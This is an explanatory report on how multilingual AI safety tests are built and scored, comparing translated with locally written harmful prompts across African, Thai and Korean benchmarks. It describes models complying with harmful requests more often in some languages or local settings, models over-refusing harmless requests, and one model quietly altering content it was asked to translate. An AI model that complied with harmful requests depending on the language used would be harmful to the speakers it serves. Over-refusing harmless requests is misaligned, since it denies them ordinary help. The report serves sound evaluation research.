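# Translated versus natively written harmful prompts as measures of multilingual safety

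## How non-English safety prompts are made and scored

A safety test measures how often a language model helps with requests it should refuse. Evaluators assemble a set of harmful prompts and send each one to the model. A judge, which may be a person or a second language model, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The share of prompts that get an unsafe response is the model's unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. A model that gives unsafe responses to 12 of 200 prompts has an unsafe rate of 6%.

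Most safety testing happens in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, more than 90% of which covered only English. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is safe in Swahili or Bengali needs prompts in those languages. The two main ways to get them are to translate an English set or to have native speakers write a new one. Translation is far cheaper, but critics think it tests the wrong things, or at least too few of the right ones. The evidence on whether the choice changes the results is rather unclear, partly because many prompt sets called "native" started out in English.

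### What the judge counts

A model that gives no harmful answer may have refused the request or deflected it. A deflection is an irrelevant answer, often given because the model did not understand the question. Scoring that labels responses only as safe or unsafe counts both as safe, so a model with poor Swahili can appear safe in Swahili.

Some benchmarks label deflection separately. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, used a judge to sort responses into jailbroken (the harmful answer), refused and deflected. For GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, the unsafe rate was similar in English (39.9%) and the African languages (38.1%), but refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. A reader who saw only the unsafe rate would miss this shift. Other teams have different terms for much the same behaviour. Choi and colleagues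 report a "neutral-safe rate", and *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses "incidental non-assistance".

Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. Evaluators measure it by including benign prompts. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet using *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark in 12 languages. The model's vulnerability score (lower is safer) was better in Arabic (6.97) and Thai (5.93) than in English (13.95), but the model was also highly prone to over-refusal in Arabic and Thai.

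Judges do not all draw the line in the same place, either. Choi and colleagues count partial or indirect guidance as a successful attack, while Akinode and colleagues require a response that substantively fulfils the harmful request. An unsafe rate of 30% on one benchmark and 20% on another may therefore reflect nothing but the labelling rules. (Judges also make more mistakes in low-resource languages, those with little text online.)

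### From literal translation to real speech

Non-English prompts range from literal translations to text that people typed for their own purposes. The examples below are invented and harmless, but a real test would use harmful requests instead.

| Type of prompt | How it comes about | Example for a test in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Translated prompt | A translator puts an English request into Swahili and leaves the scenario alone | "How do I return a kettle to Target without a receipt?", in Swahili, although Target has no shops in Kenya |
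| Adapted prompt | The translator also swaps in local names, institutions or settings | The same question about Naivas, a Kenyan supermarket chain |
| Local authorship in English, then translation | A Kenyan author writes a new request in English and a translator puts it into Swahili | "I sent an M-Pesa payment to the wrong number. How do I reverse it?" (M-Pesa is a mobile money service) |
| Natively written prompt | A Swahili speaker composes the request in Swahili, with no English source | A question in everyday Swahili about how to ask a savings group's treasurer for the accounts without giving offence |
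| Collected text | Researchers gather what Swahili speakers have already posted or typed | A forum post, half Swahili and half English, asking the minibus fare to Rongai |

Prompts along this scale differ in the language they were first written in and in their subject matter, and the two can vary independently. The M-Pesa question has locally grounded content, meaning content tied to a country's own groups, laws, institutions or events, but it was first written in English. A Swahili speaker could also write a question in idiomatic Swahili about kettles that has nothing to do with Kenya.

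TukaBench covers the first three rows of the table. It includes translations of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard English set, with the Western context intact. Two native speakers also adapted the same 100 prompts to African settings, in English, before translation. Writers based in Nigeria composed a further 343 in English, and the team kept only those that GPT-5.2 did not trivially refuse, a filter that raises the unsafe rate of the remaining prompts. Every African-language prompt in the benchmark went through machine translation and human correction, so even the locally authored ones are not natively written in the sense used here.

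Collected text is the most authentic material available. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, for example, contains 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. However, most people posting on a forum are not asking a language model for anything. Ning and colleagues, who took sentences from forums and social media, had to filter them with automatic harm detectors and then build test questions around them.

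### What "native" means

Papers use the word "native" for several of these rows, so readers have to check which one each paper means. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) use it to describe paid speakers who wrote prompts from scratch. Ning and colleagues call their scraped posts "native data". Choi and colleagues use "native-language" for queries that a language model generates in the target language. The model generates 16 candidates per topic, a second model keeps the best four, and two native speakers choose three, so people select the prompts but don't write them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses "natively translated" for templates that are translations.

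Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as native. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) scored 37 benchmarks on several criteria, including how native their data was. The top mark covered text that speakers wrote, text that researchers elicited and text from native-language sources. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks blind, the two agreed poorly on this item, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They attributed most of their disagreements to loose definitions, which they then tightened.

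The prompts in AfriGuard, a dataset by Azime and colleagues, are based on local scenarios but were written in English by a model and then translated. The dataset covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. The team drew ten categories of harm from JailbreakBench, company usage policies and work on AI governance in Africa. They gave xAI's Grok 3 a country and a category, and it generated realistic local scenarios in English, around 500 per language. Three native speakers rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. They approved almost all of the scenarios in every language except Wolof, where they approved about 85%. Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario, or roughly 2,000 prompts per language. Native speakers labelled the prompts, Google Translate translated them into the African languages, and reviewers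 corrected the translations.

One of the harmless prompts asks, in Swahili, about the legal requirements for registering a non-governmental organisation in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Swahili was translated from English. But when Azime and colleagues report results, they call the African-language versions "native" and the English originals "English translations".

The AfriGuard team had decent reasons for generating the prompts, one of which was to spare annotators repeated contact with disturbing material. Since both versions of a prompt ask for the same thing, a gap in results between them is useful evidence about language. It doesn't show how Hausa speakers would phrase a harmful request, or which ones they would think of making. In this report's terms, AfriGuard's unsafe prompts are translated prompts with locally grounded content.

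### How translation became the default

The early multilingual prompt sets were translations. Two of the best known, XSafety and MultiJail, date from 2023 and were translated by different methods.

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety from 2,800 items, 200 for each of 14 safety issues, in ten languages. Thirteen of the issues came from a Chinese dataset and one from an English source. The team avoided the well-known English sets from OpenAI and Anthropic because models might already have been trained on them. They removed China-specific items by hand, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid $3,000 for two rounds of professional proofreading, which changed 15.5% and then 3.4% of the sentences. Proofreaders could reword a sentence if its harm did not carry over into the other culture, so some prompts are adaptations. Most of the set was originally written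 in Chinese and then translated into English, although Choi and colleagues, like Ning and colleagues, describe XSafety as a translation of English prompts.

MultiJail, introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), started from 315 English prompts. Fifteen came from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and 300 were opening lines from Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages under instructions to preserve the meaning, and a separate group checked a sample.

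Both teams found that then-current models were safest in English. On MultiJail, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 0.63% in English and averaged 10.19% across the other nine languages. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations from five families of closed models were more vulnerable on MultiJail in English than in low-resource languages.

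In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues collected human-written prompts on a larger scale for the Aya Red-teaming dataset, paying native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 prompts in each. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a steady shift since then beyond translation and towards more culturally varied designs. The shift is incomplete. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, including 10 that test general ability, and classed 8 as fully native-authored, 2 as fully translated, 2 as fully synthetic and 25 as some mixture.

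Cost explains much of the reliance on translation. Proofreading XSafety's translations cost about 12 cents per sentence. Mustafa and Wu note that professionals who worked on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts adapted into 28 languages, were paid between 19 and 54 dollars an hour, and that AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions. Translation is also fast enough to cover languages for which nobody is likely to recruit a team of writers soon. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages.

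Translation yields matched items, which is a better argument for it than its low cost. If prompt 47 in Bengali asks for the same thing as prompt 47 in English, a difference between the two responses cannot come from one request being more harmful than the other. Migone's measure depends on this pairing. It is the share of prompts handled safely in English that draw a harmful answer in another language, and the mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. It cannot be calculated for prompts that have no English version. Aakanksha and colleagues made a translated set as a control alongside their human-written prompts, in case their writers differed in how harmful a prompt they produced.

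### What critics say translation misses

Some of the criticism concerns simple translation mistakes. Ning and colleagues checked samples of 500 prompts and found errors in 71% of a language model's unaided Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Mustafa and Wu cite another team that translated with ChatGPT, which refused to translate some unsafe content and quietly altered some of the rest. These problems are serious if evaluators are careless, but care can largely fix them. After automatic refinement and human review, Ning and colleagues reduced the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

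The complaint about coverage is harder to answer because proofreading a translation cannot add harms that the original prompts left out. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud built around *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant pays a large lump-sum deposit in place of monthly rent. Translating a generic English prompt about scams would not produce a prompt about this kind of fraud. Mustafa and Wu point to IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven categories of harm specific to the country, including misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. IndoSafety also argues that translated prompts miss the informal registers in which people actually write.

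Translated sets leave things out, but the direct evidence that these omissions change a model's score is weaker than some critics suggest. Ai2 states that reliance on English and translated datasets has led to underestimates of toxicity, but toxic language in a model's output is different from compliance with a harmful request. Mustafa and Wu write that native-authored benchmarks "consistently surface vulnerabilities that translated benchmarks miss", citing LinguaSafe and IndoSafety. However, their own scoring table marks both as hybrids.

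Do translated and natively written prompts give the same unsafe rates for the same model? If not, do models still rank in the same order with both? And where the two disagree, which should an evaluator trust when deciding whether a model is fit to deploy to people who will use it in Swahili?

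## What a difference between the two prompt sets can consist of

A test's unsafe rate estimates how often a model would respond unsafely to some larger population of harmful requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two such rates makes sense only if the tests measure similar quantities and each does so accurately. The first condition fails easily. They describe a study that reported success on 31% of prompts for one attack method and 89% for another. The first method got one response per prompt, while the second got 392 and was scored only on the most promising one. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries.

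Translated and natively written sets usually get the same number of tries, but they contain different requests. A gap between their rates of unsafe responses could come from the language, the subject matter or incidental differences in how the sets were made.

### Language, content and their interaction

R(language, content) is a model's unsafe rate on prompts in a given language and with a given kind of content. Two languages and two kinds of content give four rates. The numbers here are invented.

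| | Generic content | Kenyan content |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 10% | 25% |
| **Swahili** | 10% | 25% |

Three differences between the cells matter:

- Language effect = R(Swahili, generic) − R(English, generic)
- Content effect = R(English, Kenyan) − R(English, generic)
- Interaction = [R(Swahili, Kenyan) − R(Swahili, generic)] − [R(English, Kenyan) − R(English, generic)]

In this example the language effect is 0, the content effect is 15 points and the interaction is 0, so prompts about Kenya score 15 points higher in both English and Swahili. An evaluator who has only the Swahili row would see 10% for the translated set and 25% for the "native" set, and might conclude that translation hides how unsafe the model is in Swahili. The translated set did miss the Kenyan content, but extra safety training in Swahili would be the wrong remedy for a gap that also exists in English.

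Because both sets are in Swahili, the language effect drops out of the comparison between them:

R(Swahili, Kenyan) − R(Swahili, generic) = content effect + interaction

Only the interaction is specific to Swahili. If the English rate on Kenyan content were 12% instead of 25%, the content effect would be 2 points and the interaction 13, but the Swahili row would not change, so the English row is needed to tell the two cases apart. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) fills all four cells for English and Korean, but most benchmarks don't.

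(Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the arithmetic. Suppose the rates are 5% and 10% in English and 10% and 20% in Swahili. Subtraction gives an interaction of 5 points, but local content doubles the rate in both languages, so on a ratio scale there is none.)

### Other sources of a gap

"Content" in the table above covers a lot. Two sets can differ in several ways that have little to do with Kenya or Swahili.

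| Feature of a prompt set | Effect on its unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| More prompts from harm categories that the model seldom refuses | Raises it |
| Milder requests | Raises it if the judge counts any answer as unsafe, and lowers it if the judge looks for real harm |
| Longer prompts | No fixed direction |
| Blunter wording | Lowers it |
| A selection filter | Raises it, most of all for the model that did the filtering |
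| Poor fluency or mistranslation | Lowers it if the model misses the point, and raises it if the model misses only the harm |
| Judge error | Missed unsafe responses lower it, and false alarms raise it |

A difference in the mix of harm categories can by itself produce a large gap in unsafe rates. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of weapons prompts and 30% of harassment prompts, its unsafe rate is 10% on a set with 80% weapons prompts and 20% harassment prompts. The same model's rate is 25% if the proportions are reversed. Real categories vary at least this much. On one set of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, models had overall rates of 31% to 52%, with rates of 80% to 94% in some categories. Translated and local sets will rarely have the same mix, since a translation keeps the categories of its English source, whereas Choi and colleagues drew up 25 subcategories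 of harm for each country. An evaluator can correct for this by giving each category the same weight in both sets, if the categories overlap.

Severity also explains part of those high figures. Many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Translated sets have the same weakness. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. Local details may also make a prompt more severe. *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that naming a local extremist group can make a request worse than the English prompt whose harm label it inherited. Models may then be more likely to refuse, unless they do not recognize the group.

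Wording can affect whether a model complies even when the request stays the same. When Lee and colleagues reduced their elaborate prompts to one or two plain sentences, models complied with only 9.6% of them on average. Paid writers told to get past a model's defences will probably write less blunt prompts than the typical one-line benchmark prompt. Their prompts will often be longer too, but the extra text can either disguise the harm or spell it out. Paraphrasing alone had mixed effects in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Paraphrases of English prompts from WildGuardMix raised the unsafe rates of all seven models by up to 3.7 points, while paraphrases of those from HarmBench did not.

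A selection filter is perhaps the easiest of these differences to overlook. Suppose writers draft 500 prompts and a model answers 50 harmfully, a rate of 10%. The team then discards 300 prompts that the model refused. The same 50 harmful responses now come from 200 prompts, so the rate is 25%. Other models will show a smaller rise if they refuse different prompts. TukaBench applied such a filter to its locally authored prompts but not to its translated ones. Selection can also favour the English version. Lee and colleagues refined their prompts against mostly American models, and they suspect that translation and local substitutions weakened some of the attacks.

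Evaluators can check for poor fluency. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of what models lose through safety training in different languages, used automatic quality scores and native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language, and repeated the scoring on back-translated text. The best and worst languages differed by about 0.06 on one quality scale, which according to the study is far too little to explain its safety results. This is reasonable evidence, but translation quality and safety scores can't be compared point for point, and an average can hide a few terrible translations.

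Judge error follows a simple formula. If the true unsafe rate is α, then on average:

observed rate = (share of unsafe responses caught × α) + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make their rates look different when they are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the observed rates are 60% and 46% because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more unsafe responses on the other.

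In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, a model judge and human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of ten languages. If both prompt sets are in Swahili, errors from a judge's poor Swahili affect both and partly cancel out, but errors from its poor knowledge of local harms do not. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asia, includes a check of 400 judgments. The judge had passed 33 unsafe responses as safe and flagged 15 safe ones as unsafe, so it understated the unsafe rate in that sample by 4.5 percentage points. The unsafe responses it missed included some that promoted caste stereotypes, a kind of harm that a locally written set is supposed to find.

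### Comparing languages or predicting local behaviour

Testing whether a model is less safe in Swahili than in English calls for a different sample of prompts than estimating how often it will do harm once Kenyans are using it.

A comparison of languages needs the same requests in each, and it hardly matters whether Kenyans would make them. Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison using MultiJail. They model the chance of a safe response using the model's general robustness, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and a remaining gap specific to that prompt in that language. They can separate these factors because every prompt exists in all ten languages.

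A well-translated prompt can still fail to match the original. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme remaining gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those 12, the framing had shifted, which could make a request sound less threatening or more formal than the original. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in an item about song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so the item measured its ability instead of its safety.

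Predicting how a model will behave in Kenya requires prompts that resemble what Kenyans will send, with topics, phrasing and mixtures of languages in realistic proportions. The prompts don't need English counterparts. Natively written prompts probably come closer to this than translations do, but they are not a random sample of real requests either, because a paid writer has imagined what a malicious person would ask. If the writer covers ten harm categories evenly, the proportions reflect that plan and may not match those of real requests.

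A matched comparison does not by itself show how often a model would respond unsafely to natively written prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested one open-weight model on 75 machine-translated prompts. None of the English responses were unsafe, against 9.3% across five other languages. The note calls these figures a lower bound, because English-centred safety filters perform much worse on prompts fully localised to African languages. But a filter's accuracy doesn't measure how often a model responds unsafely, and the content effect could be negative. If local prompts were blunter or more recognisably criminal, the unsafe rate on them could be lower than the measured one.

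### How much could be chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p on n prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). On 100 prompts, this is 3 percentage points for an unsafe rate of 10% and 4 points for a rate of 20%. If the two rates come from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of their difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap of 10 points, from 0.2 to 19.8. With 19 unsafe responses in the second set instead of 20, the interval would include zero.

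That calculation slightly understates the uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in which the usual 95% interval for a single rate on 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions. The Wilson intervals here are 5.5% to 17.4% for the first set and 13.3% to 28.9% for the second. The usual formula is least reliable when a model gives no unsafe responses, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0%. For 0 out of 75, the Wilson interval is 0% to 4.9%.

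Miller's sample-size formula implies that two separate sets need about 200 prompts each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, and about 680 each for rates of 10% and 15%.

Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are hard for a model to refuse in any version. Suppose the two sets are matched versions of the same 100 requests, with 10 failing in the first version, 20 in the second, and 7 in both. Then 3 requests fail only in the first version and 13 only in the second. The standard error of the difference is √((0.16 − 0.10²)/100), or 3.9 points, and the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 17.6 points. If all 10 requests that failed in the first version also failed in the second, the interval would be between 4.1 and 15.9 points.

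Pairing prompts does not make up for a very small sample. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, 5 of the 75 prompts failed in Tagalog and none in English. An exact test on the pairs gives a p-value of 0.06, so chance could still explain the Tagalog result taken alone. Swahili and Bengali had 8 failures each, which gives a p-value below 0.01 for each language.

Natively written prompts have no partners in the translated set, so a comparison between the two sets can't use pairing to narrow its confidence interval. Two models' answers to the same native prompts can still be paired. Translating one set into many languages also adds less information than the same number of independent prompts would. Miller found that the standard error on a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages was 1.62 points after allowing for the repetition, and 0.86 if each version was counted as an independent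 question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### A test of native writing alone

The two-by-two table leaves out the language a prompt was first written in. In existing sets, native writing almost always comes with local topics and a different mix of harms. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) partly separates these factors, though it uses factual questions instead of harmful requests. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. Asking the Bengali questions in both Bengali and English shows the effect of language. Comparing them, in Bengali, with questions translated from English shows the combined effect of local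 topics and native writing. Scores on local and translated questions differed by up to 22 points for some models and languages, but the differences roughly cancelled out across languages. Because the writers had to choose local topics, the data cannot show the effect of native writing alone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing safety benchmark is fully natively authored, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. A suitable experiment would start with several hundred briefs, each specifying a request's goal, harm category, severity, setting and rough length. For each brief, two bilingual Kenyans would be randomly assigned to write the request, one in Swahili and the other in English. A professional would translate the English version into Swahili. Nobody would discard a prompt because a model refused it. Native speakers who did not know the origin of each prompt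 would confirm that the two versions were equally severe and label the responses. The evaluator could then compare the versions brief by brief, and a consistent difference would be due to composing in Swahili rather than translating into it.

Such a test would leave out the choice of topic, which is much of what native writers are supposed to contribute. To measure its effect, the evaluator could ask other Kenyan writers to write Swahili prompts without a brief, and compare the unsafe rate on these prompts with the rate on the Swahili prompts written to a brief.

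## Benchmarks that put translated and locally grounded prompts side by side

No existing benchmark isolates native writing in this way, but several contain both translated prompts and locally grounded ones. The papers introducing them usually report that models are less safe on the local prompts, and some conclude that translated tests understate the danger of deploying a model abroad. TukaBench provides the best evidence for this view because it includes English versions of its African prompts. However, those versions also weaken the view, because moving a request to an African setting made models less safe by a larger margin in English than in the African languages.

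### How the TukaBench prompts differ

Akinode and colleagues tested prompts in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba. They based their translated and adapted sets on 100 JailbreakBench prompts, ten in each of ten harm categories.

The translators of the adapted prompts changed details again to suit speakers of each language, such as by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in the Swahili version. They were instructed not to alter the underlying request. However, JailbreakBench prompts contain few names to replace, so the two people who adapted them in English had to add material. Akinode and colleagues describe the adapted prompts as richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them.

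The 343 locally authored prompts have no counterparts in JailbreakBench. Writers based in Nigeria drafted them in English without seeing JailbreakBench, so that they wouldn't imitate its style. They covered subjects such as local government, regional conflicts, mob justice and mobile-money scams. Translators later moved many of the scenarios to East or Southern Africa. Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of this set, compared with 20% of JailbreakBench, and only three prompts concern economic harm. A higher unsafe rate on the locally authored set could therefore come partly from its mix of categories.

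It could also come from the selection filter, which removed drafts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. The filter can't have been very strict, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83% of the remaining English prompts in the main test. Its unsafe rate on them was 9.3%, the lowest of the nine models with full published results. The filter probably still raised the rates somewhat, but we can't tell by how much without a count of the discarded drafts.

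### The African setting mattered more in English

Akinode and colleagues sent each prompt to the models without any added attack and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. Their published averages pool English with the African languages, which hides the difference between them, so the table below reports them separately. The African-language figures are averages over seven languages, or six for Grok-3, which has no isiXhosa results.

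| Model | English, original | English, adapted | African languages, translated | African languages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 23% | 15.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Grok-3 | 26% | 34% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% | 20% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 17% | 32.1% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
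| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 21% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 12% | 19.3% | 20.3% |
| **Average** | **5.8%** | **17.0%** | **15.3%** | **20.5%** |

Adaptation raised the average unsafe rate by 11.2 points in English (the content effect) and by 5.2 points in the African languages, so the interaction is −6.0 points. The increase was also larger in English in relative terms, since the English rate almost tripled while the African rate rose by about a third.

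DeepSeek-3.2 refused all 100 of the original English prompts but gave harmful answers to 12 of the adapted ones. In the African languages, adaptation changed its rate of harmful answers by between −3 and +5 points, and by 1 point on average, so testing it only on translated prompts would have given a rate very close to the one on adapted prompts. The same test would have greatly underestimated GPT-4o's rate, which rose with adaptation in all seven languages, from 9% to 24% in Swahili and from 20% to 40% in Yoruba.

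GPT-5.2 is the only model whose unsafe rate rose by more percentage points in the African languages (8.6) than in English (6). Most of the African-language increase came from Chichewa (2% to 17%), Igbo (3% to 17%) and Swahili (0% to 11%). This pattern would be expected if a model's safety training failed specifically on African content in African languages. GPT-5.2 may be a real exception, but the evidence is weak because the English figures rest on one unsafe response before adaptation and seven after it. Three more unsafe English responses after adaptation would have reversed the comparison. The relative increase was also larger in English (sevenfold) than in the African languages (fourfold).

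Akinode and colleagues conclude that "translation-only benchmarks systematically underestimate deployment risk". Their results support the direction of this claim reasonably well. The adapted prompts had a higher unsafe rate than the translated ones in 48 of the 62 combinations of model and African language, and a lower rate in 12. The average unsafe rate was 5.8% for the English originals, 15.3% for the translated prompts, and 20.5% for the prompts that were both translated and adapted, so translation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase.

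Adapting the prompts but leaving them in English would have covered slightly more of it, with a rate of 17.0%. The effects of the two changes overlap, so they don't add up. A developer who can't afford translators could learn a good deal from English prompts about African institutions. Those prompts would also be a fair test of how Nigerians might use a chatbot in English.

### Differences among the African languages

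Averaging over seven languages conceals a further pattern. The next table gives the average over the nine models for each language, in order of the rate on the translated prompts. (The isiXhosa row leaves out Grok-3.)

| Language | Translated (original in English) | Adapted | Locally authored |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| Swahili | 8.6% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Amharic | 11.0% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
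| isiXhosa | 13.4% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Hausa | 13.9% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Igbo | 17.8% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Chichewa | 18.0% | 21.6% | 19.9% |
| Yoruba | 22.4% | 25.4% | 21.2% |

The lower a language's rate on translated prompts, the more adaptation raised it. The rise was 9.0 points in Swahili, 4.2 in Igbo and 3.0 in Yoruba. Some of this pattern is due to chance, because a language whose rate on translated prompts was low by chance will tend to show a bigger rise. A real effect is also plausible. Swahili has the most text online of the seven African languages, so models' safety training may work nearly as well in Swahili as in English on familiar requests, and fail on unfamiliar ones as it does in English.

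These figures support the claim that translated tests understate risk in Swahili, where the unsafe rate on adapted prompts was double the rate on translated ones. They offer little support for it in Yoruba, where locally authored prompts had a slightly lower unsafe rate than translated ones, despite the selection filter.

Two models also had lower unsafe rates on the locally authored prompts than on the translated ones across the African languages as a whole. The rate fell from 32.1% to 29.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 29.8% to 28.8% for Grok-3. In English, all nine models had higher unsafe rates on the locally authored prompts than on the JailbreakBench originals, usually by a wide margin. The average English rate on the locally authored prompts (22.5%) was slightly higher than the average in the African languages (20.1%).

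### Why might the effects overlap?

Akinode and colleagues point out that the adapted and locally authored sets gave similar results although different people made them by different methods. They attribute the similarity to the African names, institutions and kinds of harm that both sets contain. This is a sensible argument, but the sets are also alike in that neither is JailbreakBench.

JailbreakBench is public and widely used, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts or close imitations of them. If so, the original English prompts would give unusually low unsafe rates, and any substantial change to them would raise those rates. Either translating or adapting the prompts would have this effect, but adapting prompts that had already been translated would add little. The TukaBench figures fit this explanation well. But rewording alone is unlikely to explain the whole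 rise of 11.2 points, since paraphrasing added at most 3.7 points in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

There may also be better reasons to answer the adapted prompts. In one published pair, a request for a guide to cheating in exams becomes a question about how schools in Uganda cheat, which a journalist or a worried parent might ask. If a judge counts a helpful answer to either prompt as unsafe, the unsafe rate will rise even though the model has arguably done nothing worse. This would affect every language, including English.

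A third possibility applies only to the African languages, where adapted prompts drew more deflections than translated ones. Models may not always have understood the richer, adapted prompts, which would have kept the unsafe rate from rising further. This would partly explain why the content effect in Yoruba is small.

Researchers could test the first two explanations in English with little work by adding the same amount of detail to the JailbreakBench prompts but setting them in, say, Ohio. If the unsafe rate again rose by about 11 points, the African setting would not be the cause. TukaBench has no such control, and its result may not carry over to other regions. Lee and colleagues found that a Korean setting lowered risk scores in English for all 14 models they tested.

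### Local prompts from a different source

TukaBench builds its translated and adapted sets from the same 100 requests, whereas benchmarks for Thai and Korean compare translated prompts with local prompts about different things.

For *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai and tested 24 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and several models tuned for Thai. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses, and the team averaged the two unsafe rates. The rate was consistently higher on prompts specific to Thailand than on general ones, though the paper plots this comparison without giving the numbers. The team takes the difference as evidence that models need safety training tailored to Thai culture.

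The general prompts make up 48.1% of the benchmark. They come from Do-Not-Answer, an English set that Grok 3 translated and Thai annotators revised. The Thai-specific prompts make up the other 51.9% and have several origins:

- About a fifth of the whole benchmark comes from data that developers had used to train Typhoon 2, a family of Thai models, to behave safely.
- Grok 3 wrote prompts involving Thai slang, stereotypes, personal names, companies and government bodies, which native speakers then checked.
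- Templates turned false claims listed by Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into prompts.
- Annotators wrote prompts by hand that break the rules in a Thai book of etiquette.

Only the last group clearly consists of natively written prompts. More importantly, every general prompt is translated from Do-Not-Answer, while every Thai-specific prompt comes from other sources. The gap between the two halves therefore reflects both the Thai content and any other differences between the sources, such as length, bluntness and severity.

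A particular worry is that the two halves differ in severity. The Thai half includes harms that the general half lacks, such as bad manners, damage to cultural heritage and content that is disrespectful to the monarchy. (The public version omits the 65 monarchy prompts to comply with Thai regulations.) Helping someone break a rule of etiquette is much less dangerous than helping with a serious crime, but each counts as one unsafe response. Some models may also treat such requests as harmless because the requests are harmless by the standards the models were trained on. That would be a failure to follow Thai norms, but it would not show that translated tests miss dangerous behaviour.

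The four Typhoon 2 models in the test may well have seen part of the Thai-specific half during their safety training. This flaw probably works against the team's finding, because it would lower the models' unsafe rates on that half. A bigger flaw is that the test has no English version, so the results can't show whether the problem is specific to Thai.

### A Korean benchmark with the opposite result

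Local prompts do not always draw more unsafe responses than translated ones. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept both images and text. The average unsafe rate was 37.9% on the mostly translated half of the benchmark and 30.9% on the half specific to Korea. Nine of the 12 models had a lower unsafe rate on the Korean-specific half.

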